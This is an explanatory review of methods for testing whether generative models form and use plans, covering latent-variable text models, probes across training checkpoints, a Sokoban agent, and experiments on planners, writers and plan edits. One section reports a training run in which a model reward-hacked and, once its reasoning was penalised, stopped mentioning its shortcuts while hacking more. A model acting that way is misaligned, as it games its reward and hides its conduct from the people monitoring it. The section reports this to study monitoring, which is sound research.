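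The remedy used by He and colleagues is to update the inference network many times, typically 30 to 100, before each decoder update. They do this until the mutual information on held-out text stops rising, usually within five passes through the data, and then train normally. With this schedule, the points moved along the diagonal, where the inference network and the true posterior agree.

They also tested the schedule on real text, with a latent of 32 numbers. The table gives averages over five runs on the Yahoo collection. The first column of numbers is the negative log probability per text, where lower is better. A latent dimension counts as active if its mean varies noticeably from text to text.

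| Model | Neg. log probability | KL term | Mutual information | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No latent | 328.0 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| KL penalty cut to 0.2 of its weight | 332.2 | 19.1 | 3.3 | 20.4 |
| Frequent inference updates | 328.2 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Frequent updates, KL penalty phased in | 326.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 15.0 |

The model with the reduced penalty has the highest KL term but predicts text worst. Only 3.3 of its 19.1 nats are mutual information. The other 15.8 are mismatch, which means the prior seldom produces the latents the decoder learned to work with. A high KL term can also be misleading during training. When He and colleagues trained a model on Yelp reviews and phased in the penalty without the extra updates, the KL term rose early while the mutual information stayed small, and the model then collapsed.

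Frequent inference updates made training 2.2 times as long on Yahoo and 3.7 times as long on Yelp. But with only ten per decoder update, the mutual information on Yelp reached just 1.0, compared with 2.5 with thirty. Even in the successful models, the plan carries little information, since three nats are only enough to distinguish about twenty equally common kinds of text.

Wu, Wang and Wang (2020), in *On the Encoder-Decoder Incompatibility in Variational Text Modeling and Beyond*, followed the same process through gradients, which measure how much one quantity responds to a small change in another. They compared a VAE with a deterministic autoencoder, which encodes and reconstructs text without sampling or a KL penalty. At intervals during training on Yelp, they changed the encoded text slightly and measured three responses:

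- The reconstruction loss became slightly more responsive early on and then steadily less so, whereas in the autoencoder its response kept growing. After the early stage, the VAE's encoder was getting little guidance on how to help the decoder.
- The response of the KL penalty shrank from about step 2,500 onwards, as the inferred latents moved closer to the prior.
- The signal that the decoder receives at first became responsive even faster than in the autoencoder. Then the growth slowed, and finally the response declined.

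The last curve fits He and colleagues' account, in which the decoder starts using the latent and later stops. It is worth adding to the procedure because it tracks what reaches the decoder, which the KL term and the usual estimate of mutual information do not. But a falling curve doesn't have to end in complete collapse. On Yelp, Wu and colleagues' VAE finished with a KL term of 7.2 and a perplexity of 54.3, better than the 57.3 of a model without a latent.

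Their results also show how rough the estimates can be. They report 8.28 nats of mutual information for that VAE, which is more than the KL term, even though the identity above rules this out. Both figures come from sampling, so the excess is probably estimation error. A change of one nat between checkpoints may therefore not reflect a real change in the model.

### Pitfalls in comparing checkpoints

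A latent code can change its meaning between checkpoints. Cluster 17 may correspond to happy endings at step 10,000 and to bad weather at step 20,000, even if diversity and mutual information stay the same. Anchor words are safer because their dictionary meanings don't change, but a decoder can still learn to use them differently. The inspector can check for these changes by giving the same plans to the decoder at each checkpoint and comparing the stories.

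Emergent plans have no codes until someone extracts them, and extracting them separately from each checkpoint introduces differences that training did not cause. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Autoencoders fitted separately to two checkpoints number their features differently and find partly different ones. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) avoids this problem by fitting one shared set of features to several checkpoints at once. In the open model OLMo-1B, features that detect line breaks lasted throughout training, while simple word detectors gave way to more abstract grammatical ones. These are features of grammar, but the same method could follow a feature for a planned word.

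A probe trained once and applied to every checkpoint reads information from one fixed direction. If training rotates the representation, the probe fails even though the information is still there. The accuracy of a probe trained on the final checkpoint may also rise over training simply because the checkpoints become more similar to the final one. Retraining the probe at each checkpoint solves both problems, but a retrained probe can detect information that the model can't yet use.

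That gap can be large early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained new probes at 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. By step 512 the probe was nearly perfect, while the model's own choices were still at chance. This is partly because the readout, the matrix that turns the last activation into a score for each token, is also still being trained. In Pythia-1B at step 1,000, the activation after "The keys to the cabinet" favoured "is" when scored with that checkpoint's readout and "are" when scored with the final one.

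Using a readout from a later checkpoint isn't a reliable fix either. On that set of sentences, it raised accuracy at step 1,000 from 80% to 92.5%. But when the researchers rotated the final readout to best match the early one, accuracy fell to 56.6%, so the gain depended on how the two checkpoints' directions happened to line up. An inspector should report results from a retrained probe, a fixed probe and the model's own output side by side, along with a probe on the untrained model to show what was decodable before training.

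The easiest mistake is to print a few plans from an early checkpoint and a few from a late one. Suppose 40% of the plans look sensible at every checkpoint, so nothing has improved. With five plans from each, there is a 91% chance that the early five include a bad one and the late five a good one, and showing only those two would falsely suggest striking progress. Choosing the titles in advance and hiding the checkpoint from the raters prevents this.

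Small samples can mislead even when they aren't cherry-picked. If true adherence is 73%, an estimate from five stories of five plan words each has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With 200 stories it is about 1.4 points, or somewhat more if the words within a story tend to succeed or fail together. Results also vary between training runs, so a single run is limited evidence. Across He and colleagues' five runs with the reduced penalty, which differed only in their random starting points, the number of active dimensions had a mean of 20.4 and a standard deviation of 6.8.

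### A plan that emerged in a game-playing agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest record of a plan emerging during training. The paper is about a neural network that plays Sokoban, not a text generator. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid, and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The network has no built-in planning module.

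Bush and colleagues used linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". The probes used only the 32 numbers that a layer holds for that square. Together, the predictions form a map of arrows that a person can read as a route.

Training lasted 250 million moves, and the researchers examined a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million. They retrained the probes each time because the correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, which changes as it learns. They scored the probes with macro F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as the very common "never". An agent that plans should benefit from more time to compute, so they also tested for planning-like behaviour by making the agent stand still for five steps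 before playing and counting how many more of 1,000 levels it then solved.

During training, the agent's benefit from thinking time rose along with the probes' ability to decode its future moves, and became reliable only once the probes could decode them well. The decoded plans also improved while the agent paused to think. This improvement first appeared early in training, at about the same stage as the agent began to solve more levels when given thinking time.

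The correlation alone is weak evidence, especially as the 50 checkpoints come from a single run. But Bush and colleagues also intervened on the finished agent, adding the probes' directions to its activations to make it take a longer route than it normally would. In the levels where they redirected the agent itself, this worked 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random directions. They did not repeat these interventions during training, so the study doesn't show when the agent began to depend on its plan.

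Sokoban also makes plans easier to inspect. The researchers knew which squares and moves a plan would have to involve, and they could check whether they had decoded it correctly against the agent's later moves. A story has no equivalent set of squares and moves, so an inspector has to guess which aspects of it the model might have planned.

### Language models with public checkpoints

Many language models can be studied in this way. The Allen Institute for AI has published 267 checkpoints for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 alone, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about 20 checkpoints each from OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Pythia and LLM360 models to establish the order in which simple skills appear. But no one appears to have published a study that tracks planning in prose or verse across such checkpoints.

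*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) follows planning throughout training, but in small transformers that learn to find paths through graphs rather than in text generators. Their accuracy first rose to what guessing among the branches would achieve. The networks that succeeded then abruptly learned the whole multi-step strategy. In those that failed, the training loss kept falling as they memorised the training graphs. If planning in text emerges as suddenly, researchers who use widely spaced checkpoints will miss the transition, and they won't be able to tell from the training loss whether it happened.

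*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) has a suitable design, using the same prompts at every checkpoint, but it studies a different subject, how OLMo-2 models take labels from examples in the prompt. The models could copy a label that occurred twice from the first checkpoint on. The last ability to appear was retrieving the right label when each occurred only once. The 7-billion-parameter model could do this by 630 billion tokens of training, but the 1-billion-parameter model never could. Pythia-1.4B scored at chance on the same test throughout training, so its results don't show the order in which these abilities develop.

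In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared the text model Gemma-2-2B before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. They chose 60 programming tasks that the tuned model solved, and found that it planned a later token on 13 of them and improvised on 11. The untuned model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks.

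The untuned model often planned too, but badly. When it wrote a formula for tetrahedral numbers, it planned for the correct "2" and also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign produced the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. If the six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, the chance of all six being planning tasks would have been only about 1%. But the planning tasks may have been harder, and two stages are too few to show when planning began.

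Researchers have mostly compared finished models of different sizes instead of studying checkpoints from training. Hanna and Ameisen compare sizes within model families, as do Ma and Rui. *What's the plan?* covers 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) probe for features of a whole response, such as its length or a character's choices in a story, and track them across model sizes and as the response is generated.

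Comparing finished models of different sizes is a poor substitute for following one model through training. A finished small model has fewer layers and narrower activations than a large one and comes from a separate run, so it is not an early version of the large one. In the OLMo-2 study, the 1-billion-parameter model learned between 315 and 839 billion training tokens to withhold a label when none had occurred twice, while the larger model was mostly doing so by 42 billion. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) also reports that effects did not consistently grow with size among the smallest models in a family. And a comparison of finished models can't show whether planning appeared before or after the text improved.

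One test from *What's the plan?* could fill part of the gap. A model writes a couplet, then completes the second line with its last word removed and the first line hidden. If the original rhyme returns more often than chance, the line was leading up to it. The test requires no probe, so anyone could run it on each Pythia or OLMo checkpoint. The final checkpoint should complete the lines written by every checkpoint, because otherwise an improvement in guessing words would look like an improvement in planning. The early checkpoints would also have to rhyme often enough for the test to work.

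## Testing whether changes in the plan track better text

Training usually improves both the planner, the part of a generator that forms the plan, and the writer, the part that turns the plan into text. Both can improve even if the writer doesn't use the plan. To find out whether better plans contribute to better text, researchers have to change one part while keeping the other fixed.

With many training methods, we can't test whether better text comes from changes in the plan. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B to write out its thinking and then a story, and rewarded it when another language model graded the story highly. In later comparisons by an AI judge, the trained model had an Elo rating of 1419, compared with 1086 for the original. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means winning about 87% of direct comparisons. But the same weights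 produce the thinking and the story, so every update could change both, and we can't tell from the ratings how much of the gain came through better thinking.

An invented example shows what is missing. Suppose readers score stories out of ten, and the engineers can combine plans from one checkpoint with the writer from another:

| | Early writer | Late writer |
|---|---|---|
| Early plans | 5.0 | 6.5 |
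| Late plans | 5.2 | 7.0 |

Stories gain two points between the early and late matched pairs, but the late plans add only 0.2 points with the early writer and 0.5 with the late one. The rest comes from the writer. Comparing only the matched pairs would hide this, because the plans and stories improve together. How much the better plans help depends on the writer, since an early writer may not be able to carry out a detailed plan.

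Mixing checkpoints like this is easiest when the plan is in ordinary words, because the meaning of a learned code can change during training. If mixing isn't possible, the inspector can keep training time constant by comparing plans within one checkpoint. They can sample ten plans for a title, generate a story from each, and see whether the better plans lead to the better stories.

### Training the planner with a frozen writer

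In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained a planner but not the writer that used its plans. The task was to write the next chapter of a novel. The planner and writer began as copies of the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 2.5. Both received a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the story so far, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. For a chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*, the synopsis includes the sentence "Peter tells Carl that his son is missing." The planner reasoned about this material and produced a more detailed plan, which the writer received as well.

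The planner's reward depended on how much its plan helped the frozen writer predict the chapter that the novelist really wrote:

$$I = \left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right) \times 100$$

Here $y$ is the real chapter, $x$ the story material, $a$ the plan and PPL the writer's perplexity. $I$ is the percentage by which the plan lowers that perplexity. Gurung and Lapata turned it into a reward with four levels. The last column assumes a perplexity of 10.0 without a plan:

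| Improvement | Reward | Example: perplexity with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 | 10.1 |
| 0.05% to below 1% | 0.5 | 9.95 |
| 1% to below 2% | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 | 9.8 |

A fall in perplexity from 10.0 to 9.8 is a 2% improvement and earns the full reward. It amounts to about 0.02 nats per token, which adds up to about 50 nats over a chapter of 2,500 tokens.

Unlike the ELBO used to train the anchor-word model, this reward doesn't include a penalty for the information in the plan. It doesn't need one because the planner has no access to the chapter used to score its plan, so the plan can't contain anything that would be unavailable when the system writes a new chapter.

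For each chapter, training sampled 16 plans and made those with above-average rewards more probable. The writer and the chapter were the same for all 16, so the differences in reward came from the plans. Good plans were rare at first. Before training, the average improvement was −0.06%, meaning that plans on average made the real chapter very slightly harder to predict. The reward of 0.5 for a tiny improvement allowed training to reinforce slightly helpful plans early on.

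The data came from 30 novels published in 2024 or later, which the models were unlikely to have seen. Gurung and Lapata trained on 22 of them, kept four for choosing the best checkpoint and tested on the last four. The average improvements in perplexity on the test novels were:

| Genre | Trained plans | Untrained plans | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 1.68% | 0.68% | 1.00 |
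| Historical | 0.60% | −0.33% | 0.93 |
| Romance | 0.91% | 0.27% | 0.64 |
| Fantasy | 1.11% | 0.50% | 0.61 |

Since the writer never changed, the gains in the last column must come from the plans. It is unclear how far they generalise, because there were only four test novels, and only one was science fiction. In a smaller version with 3 billion parameters, training also improved the plans in every genre. But in three of the four genres, the writer still predicted the chapter slightly worse with the trained plans than with no plan.

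A chapter that is easier to predict is not the same as a chapter that people want to read. Gurung and Lapata therefore asked people who work in creative writing to compare generated chapters in pairs, with 20 judgements for each pairing. Their overall preferences were:

| Comparison | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained plans against no plan | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained plans against untrained plans | 11 | 6 | 3 |
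| Untrained plans against no plan | 12 | 6 | 2 |

Excluding ties, chapters written from trained plans won 76.5% of the time (13 to 4) against chapters written without a plan and 64.7% (11 to 6) against chapters written from untrained plans. Only the second comparison tests whether better plans go with better text, and its result is weaker. If readers had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 4 about 5% of the time. Untrained plans also beat no plan by 12 to 6, so much of the advantage of having a plan may have existed before training.

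The readers also rated separate qualities. Text written with the trained plans beat text written without a plan in 81% of decided comparisons on creativity and 80% on language, but only 53% on plot and 47% on characters. The plot result is a little odd, since one would expect a plan to help most there. Perhaps the plans could add little to the plot because every version of the writer already had the synopsis.

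Over the 60 judgements behind the table, readers' preferences correlated at 0.33 with the improvement in perplexity. This is evidence that the reward measures something readers care about, but with so few judgements the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Readers also often disagreed with each other. When three of them judged the same 20 pairs, their agreement was 0.21 on overall quality and 0.06 on language, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

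The chapters probably did not improve merely because a model was trained on these novels, since training the writer on them did not help. When Gurung and Lapata tried it, the writer repeated itself so much that they cut the worst repetitions before showing its chapters to readers. Even with those cuts, its chapters lost to the untrained writer's in 85% of comparisons.

It remains unclear which part of the plan helped. The share of three-word sequences in the planner's output that did not occur in the story material fell from 61% before training to 30% after. The trained planner was therefore restating much more of what the writer had already received, and its overlap with the character notes grew the most. In the finished chapters, the share of new sequences stayed at about 77%. The plan may help by repeating the right facts just before the chapter begins, which makes them easier for the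 writer to find, rather than by deciding what happens next. Perplexity is an average over all tokens, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. A useful control would be to give the writer extra text of the same length that only repeats the notes.

The plans that Gurung and Lapata print give another reason to be careful, because someone who tracked how tidy they looked would have missed much of what made them useful. One plan from before training opens with broken tags and long runs of the placeholder "source A says X", and an inspector would probably class it as a failure. Yet it goes on to summarise the coming chapter intelligibly, and it improved the writer's perplexity by 1.50%, enough for a reward of 0.9. The example from after training improved perplexity by 2.58% and still contains the placeholder.

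### Giving the writer a plan with no information

A writer that first has to learn what the plan means can't be frozen, but a control can show how much the writer would have improved anyway. *Learning to Plan for Language Modeling from Unlabeled Data* (Cornille, Moens and Mai, 2024) uses such a control in a study of Wikipedia articles.

They turned every sentence into a vector and sorted the vectors into 1,024 clusters. A sentence's plan is its cluster, which they call a writing action. Many of the largest clusters are easy to name. One holds sentences about where a person was born, and another those about education, such as "He has a bachelor's degree from the University of Florida." Others are about a topic rather than a step in an article, such as the cluster for Italian people and places. A separate planner predicts the next cluster from the sentences so far. A small added component passes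 this prediction to the model that writes the text, which learns to use it while training on about 285,000 articles.

The control writer went through the same training on the same articles, but it received the same writing action for every sentence. It could get used to Wikipedia's style and to the extra component, but it could learn nothing from the plan. Another version received the true cluster of each coming sentence, which shows what a perfect planner would be worth. Cornille and colleagues ran the comparison with GPT-2 and with OLMo 1B, a newer model. These are the perplexities:

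| Training and plan | GPT-2 | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training, no plan | 32.89 | 13.08 |
| Trained with the same action every time | 26.69 | 11.81 |
| Trained with predicted actions | 25.55 | 11.46 |
| Trained and tested with true actions | 23.92 | 10.99 |

With planning, GPT-2's perplexity falls by 7.3 points, from 32.89 to 25.55. Judging by the control, 6.2 of those points come from training on Wikipedia and only about 1.1 from the information in the plan. For OLMo, the plan accounts for 0.35 of the 1.62-point drop. In both models, predicted actions give a little over 40% of the improvement from true actions.

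These scores are exact because the planner always picks its most probable action given the text so far, which leaves no alternative plans to sum over. The anchor-word model's perplexity, by contrast, was only an upper bound, and it got worse with a plan. The control can't rule out that a second network would have helped without planning anything, by summarising the earlier sentences in a convenient form, because the planner's output summarises those sentences as well as predicting the next one.

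If the plan helps, one might expect a more accurate planner to help more. Cornille and colleagues' other experiments with GPT-2 give little support for this:

| Version | Planner accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 24.7% | 25.55 |
| Planner receives one averaged vector for all earlier sentences | 21.9% | 25.59 |
| Planner's output layer starts from random values | 24.3% | 25.51 |
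| Writer's table of actions starts from random values | 24.7% | 27.29 |

In the second row, accuracy falls by 2.8 percentage points and perplexity rises by 0.04. If the plan's benefit were proportional to its accuracy, perplexity would rise by roughly 0.13. In the third row, accuracy is slightly lower and perplexity slightly better. These differences are small enough to be noise, but the difference in the last row is too large for that. There, the plans are exactly the same as in the full model, but the writer starts with random vectors for the actions instead of the cluster centres, and its perplexity is worse than that of the control that received no information. The way the plan was represented to the writer affected perplexity far more than these changes in the plan's accuracy.

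Accuracy also depends on how finely the plan divides the possibilities. With more clusters, each action gives more information about the next sentence but is harder to predict, the same trade-off that shaped the anchor words. As Cornille and colleagues increased the number of clusters, the planner ranked the true action lower, yet perplexity kept improving up to 8,192 clusters. Choosing among those planners by accuracy alone would therefore have meant picking one with worse perplexity.

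A writer that follows its plan more closely can also have worse perplexity. Cornille and colleagues trained another writer with the true actions and then tested it with predicted ones. About 40% of its sentences fell into the planned cluster, compared with 20% for the writer trained with predicted actions. But its perplexity with GPT-2 was 26.94, worse than the other writer's 25.55 and the control's 26.69. Its plan was always right during training, so it learned to rely heavily on the plan, but the planner was wrong about three times in four during the test. The other writer had trained with those mistakes and had learned to give the plan less weight.

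Perplexity measures how well a model predicts articles that people wrote, not the quality of the text it generates. When Cornille and colleagues had the models generate articles, some results favoured the more obedient writer. They trained a simple model on the order of writing actions in real articles and measured how well it predicted the order in generated ones. The more obedient GPT-2 scored 92, the other planning version 206 and the control 353, where lower is better. The difference is large, but the measure uses the same clusters as the plan, so a writer that carries out plausible sequences of clusters will do well on it almost by construction. On a broader measure of how closely generated articles resemble real ones, the two planning versions of GPT-2 scored about the same, at 0.45 and 0.44. With OLMo, the less obedient version did clearly better, scoring 0.56 against 0.43.

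In *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024) extended the planner from one sentence to ten and gave the writer several possible plans at once. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 26.67 with the constant action and 25.54 with the original one-sentence planner. The best new version, with ten sampled plans of ten sentences each, reached 25.32. Planning only the next sentence therefore achieved 1.13 points of the total 1.35-point gain.

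With ten sampled plans in each case, planning five sentences ahead instead of one lowered perplexity by 0.21 points, and planning ten ahead lowered it by another 0.03. Mai and colleagues attribute the small second improvement to the uncertainty of the distant future. With only one sampled ten-sentence plan, perplexity was 25.76, worse than with the original planner, which always uses its most probable prediction. The longer plan helped only when the generator could use several samples. That makes it harder to read as an explanation, since the generator didn't follow any single plan.

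Mai and colleagues also counted how many insertions, deletions and substitutions were needed to turn the generated article's sequence of writing actions into the real article's. If longer plans gave articles a better structure, this number should have fallen. It showed no clear trend, and a stripped-down version with one of the worst perplexities had the lowest value. They conclude that the measure is noisy and that some of the earlier study's results on it also disagree with perplexity. There is therefore fairly good evidence that these plans improve prediction, but little that they improve the structure of the generated articles.

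### Keeping the outline fixed while the writer improves

The opposite experiment to Gurung and Lapata's keeps the plan fixed and trains the writer. Wan and Chen (2026) did something close to this in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*. Their story-writing agent first makes an outline that describes each chapter, and doesn't change it afterwards. As the agent writes, it keeps a structured record of characters, past events and what later chapters must do, such as follow up a planted clue or deliver a promised confrontation.

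Most of their experiments use existing models without further training, but in one they trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write single chapters by reinforcement learning. They then had the initial model and three later checkpoints write stories of about 10,000 words for 20 prompts. The initial model made the outlines, and every checkpoint used the same ones. Another language model counted contradictions and graded the writing:

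| Checkpoint | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Writing quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 15.6 | 4.80 |
| Step 16 | 16.8 | 4.60 |
| Step 32 | 14.4 | 4.86 |
| Step 48 | 12.1 | 5.20 |

By step 48, the stories had about a fifth fewer contradictions and somewhat better grades. Better outlines can't be the reason, because every checkpoint used the same ones. If each checkpoint had written its own outlines, and these had become more detailed during training, it would have been tempting to credit them for the improvement.

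The individual steps deserve less attention. For stories by a larger model, Wan and Chen estimate the noise in the contradiction count at about 0.7 with 100 prompts, which would be about 1.6 with 20. The rise at step 16 is smaller than 1.6, while the fall by step 48 is more than twice that. But the results come from one model and one training run, and in a separate check, the judge reported a contradiction of the kind it was looking for in 25% of passages that contained none.

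Fixing the outline also leaves part of what could count as a plan free to vary, because each checkpoint kept its own list of requirements for text still to be written. Half of the training reward depended on how accurately the model updated its record, so part of the improvement may come from better planning of this kind. Wan and Chen found that removing the record from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised contradictions in 20,000-word stories from 8.4 to 9.4 per 10,000 words and unresolved plot threads from 0.53 to 0.84. To isolate the writer completely, the checkpoints would have to share the record as well as the outline, which is hard because the record has to describe the chapters each checkpoint has just written.

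### When the readable plan changes and behaviour does not follow

Improvement is hard to judge in stories, but easier in tasks with a checkable result. In one such case, a readable signal moved in the opposite direction from the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that involved reward hacking, or earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The model reasoned in words before giving its solution, and often mentioned the shortcut it was about to take, so in that respect the reasoning worked like a written plan. The developers penalised shortcuts, but the penalty accidentally reached the written reasoning too.

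Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that are typical of reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

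If the last two measures can be combined, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from 11 to 46. The hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Counting suspicious words therefore missed the rise in hacking and exaggerated the change in how openly the model hacked.

A comparison run helps to explain the change, as the constant writing action did for GPT-2. In a similar run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the amount of hack-related wording stayed roughly constant. The model therefore probably stopped mentioning its shortcuts because of the penalty on its reasoning, not because of training in general. Google presents the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

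Someone who read only the model's reasoning at successive checkpoints would have seen steady improvement. The solutions were getting worse, but detecting this required scoring them independently of what the model had written about them.

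## Testing whether the text follows a written plan

A written plan is easy to experiment on because a language model takes the plan as input when it writes the rest of the text. An inspector can delete an item or type in another, let the model continue, and see what changes. Five tests together show most of the plan's effect on the text: measuring adherence, removing the plan, swapping it for another, changing one item, and paraphrasing it.

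### Five tests on one plan

Take an invented case. A user asks for a short story about a woman called Ana who inherits a mill, and the model first writes this plan:

1. Ana inherits her uncle's mill.
2. She finds forged accounts.
3. The foreman lies to her about them.
4. A flood damages the mill.
5. Ana sells the mill.

The inspector has the model write 100 stories from this plan and 100 from each of several altered versions, and records what happens in them. The table covers two events. In every story where Ana doesn't sell the mill, she keeps it.

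| What the model continues from | Flood | Ana sells |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 90% | 75% |
| No plan | 12% | 62% |
| Filler text of the same length | 11% | 63% |
| Original plan with its words shuffled | 55% | 64% |
| A different plan, with a fire, in which Ana keeps the mill | 8% | 60% |
| Original plan, "flood" changed to "fire" | 6% | 74% |
| Original plan, "sells" changed to "keeps" | 89% | 63% |
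| Original plan, paraphrased | 87% | 65% |
| Plan without item 5, and a request that says Ana keeps the mill | 90% | 7% |

The first test measures adherence, because this requires no editing. All the stories written from the original plan match item 1, 85% match item 2 and 60% match item 3. Including the flood and the sale, the average is 82%. But item 1 was already in the request, and even the stories written from the different plan match 36% of the original plan's items. Only the 46-point difference is evidence that the stories follow their plan. Adherence also depends on how specific the plan is, since almost any story would match "Ana faces a setback".

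Removing the plan cuts the share of stories with a flood from 90% to 12%, but the share with a sale only from 75% to 62%. Removing the plan also shortens the model's input, which might itself matter, so the inspector tries filler of the same length. Here the filler makes no difference. Shuffling the plan's words is a stricter control, because it keeps the vocabulary but destroys the statements. With the shuffled plan, 55% of stories still have a flood, so more than half of the plan's effect on floods may come from the mere presence of the word "flood".

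If removing the written plan had not changed the text, the model might have ignored the plan, or it might have formed the same plan in its activations and not needed the written one.

Replacing the plan shows whether the text follows the new one. It can also show whether a better plan leads to a better text, even if the model would never have written that plan itself. In this case, floods almost disappear from the stories, but Ana still sells the mill in 60% of stories written from a plan in which she keeps it.

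A swap changes everything at once, so the inspector next changes single items. Replacing "flood" with "fire" reduces floods to 6% and leaves the ending unchanged, as a clean edit should. Changing "sells" to "keeps" lowers sales by 12 points, but paraphrasing the original plan, in which Ana still sells, lowers them by 10. With 100 stories per version, the standard error of a difference between two of these figures is about 7 points, so the edit has no detectable effect beyond that of rewording.

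In the last row, the user's request says that Ana keeps the mill, and she nearly always does. So the model can write that ending, but doesn't take it from the plan. If the request had failed too, the fault would have been in the model's writing rather than its use of the plan. These stories therefore follow their plan on the flood but hardly at all on the ending, even though 75% of them end as planned.

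### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Researchers often leave out the paraphrase test, though including it can overturn a conclusion. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they only reworded a sentence in each question, it changed 14.1% of its answers. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first result doesn't by itself show that the model treats men and women differently.

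The reason, they argue, is that nobody can change a fact in a text without also changing its wording. Every edit is a bundle of the two, and a paraphrase estimates the share that belongs to wording. It should change about as many tokens as the edit does, since larger changes tend to have larger effects. For each prompt $i$, the quantity to test is

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

where $p_i$ is the original, $p_i'$ the edited version, $p_i''$ the paraphrase, and $d$ measures how far the model's output probabilities move. If $\Delta_i$ is reliably above zero on average, the edit did more than rewording does.

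Yang and colleagues applied this method to an earlier benchmark study that reported that medical models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The method did detect a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so it isn't simply too strict to find anything.

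They also recommend comparing probabilities instead of counting changed answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same, so a count misses the shift. For Ana's story, this would mean computing the probability of one fixed closing sentence, in which she signs the bill of sale, after the same story under each version of the plan. That needs far fewer stories than counting endings. Wording the edit in several ways, such as "keeps the mill" and "refuses every offer", also helps to show whether the results agree.

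### Changing single fields of a plan

The most complete set of such controls comes from *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026), a study of image generators that write a short passage of reasoning before they draw. Developers usually measure the value of this passage by switching it off. Xu and colleagues instead replaced it with other texts and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds. Their method is useful here, although image generators use plans differently from language models.

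The first test used prompts that describe a thing without naming it, and another model scored the images from 0 to 2. With the generator BAGEL, its own reasoning of about 130 words raised the score by 0.40, while filler of similar length lowered it by 0.05. A 30-word description from an unrelated language model raised the score by 0.34, which is not measurably worse than BAGEL's own reasoning. Someone who only switched the reasoning off would have credited all 0.40 points to planning, even though a sentence saying what to draw achieves nearly the same gain.

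They then wrote plans for 20 scenes. Each prompt was vague, such as "a photo of a tidy kitchen counter", and only the plan specified an object's colour, the number of objects, a left-right arrangement and the absence of some object. For each scene they generated images from the plan, the plan with one field changed, a paraphrase of the plan, and a plan that mentioned none of the four fields. A vision model then answered a multiple-choice question about each field. The table gives the results in percentage points for BAGEL and T2I-R1, a generator whose developers trained its reasoning by reinforcement learning. "State" is how much mentioning the field increases the share of correct images, "edit" is how much more often the image shows the new value after a change, and "reword" is how much paraphrasing the plan changes the share of correct images.

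| Field | BAGEL: state | edit | reword | T2I-R1: state | edit | reword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | +58 | +67 | −10 | +53 | +75 | −37 |
| Number | +17 | +10 | −2 | +15 | +12 | −25 |
| Left or right | +2 | +20 | −18 | +7 | +43 | −10 |
| Absence | −13 | +37 | −15 | 0 | +57 | −8 |

Colour is the only field that reliably carries over to the image. BAGEL's response to a left-right edit is 20 points, barely more than the 18 points it loses to a paraphrase. Writing that there is no bottle made BAGEL more likely to draw one than not mentioning bottles at all. The edits for absence still seem to work because they changed "no bottle" into a request for a bottle, so one number per field is not enough.

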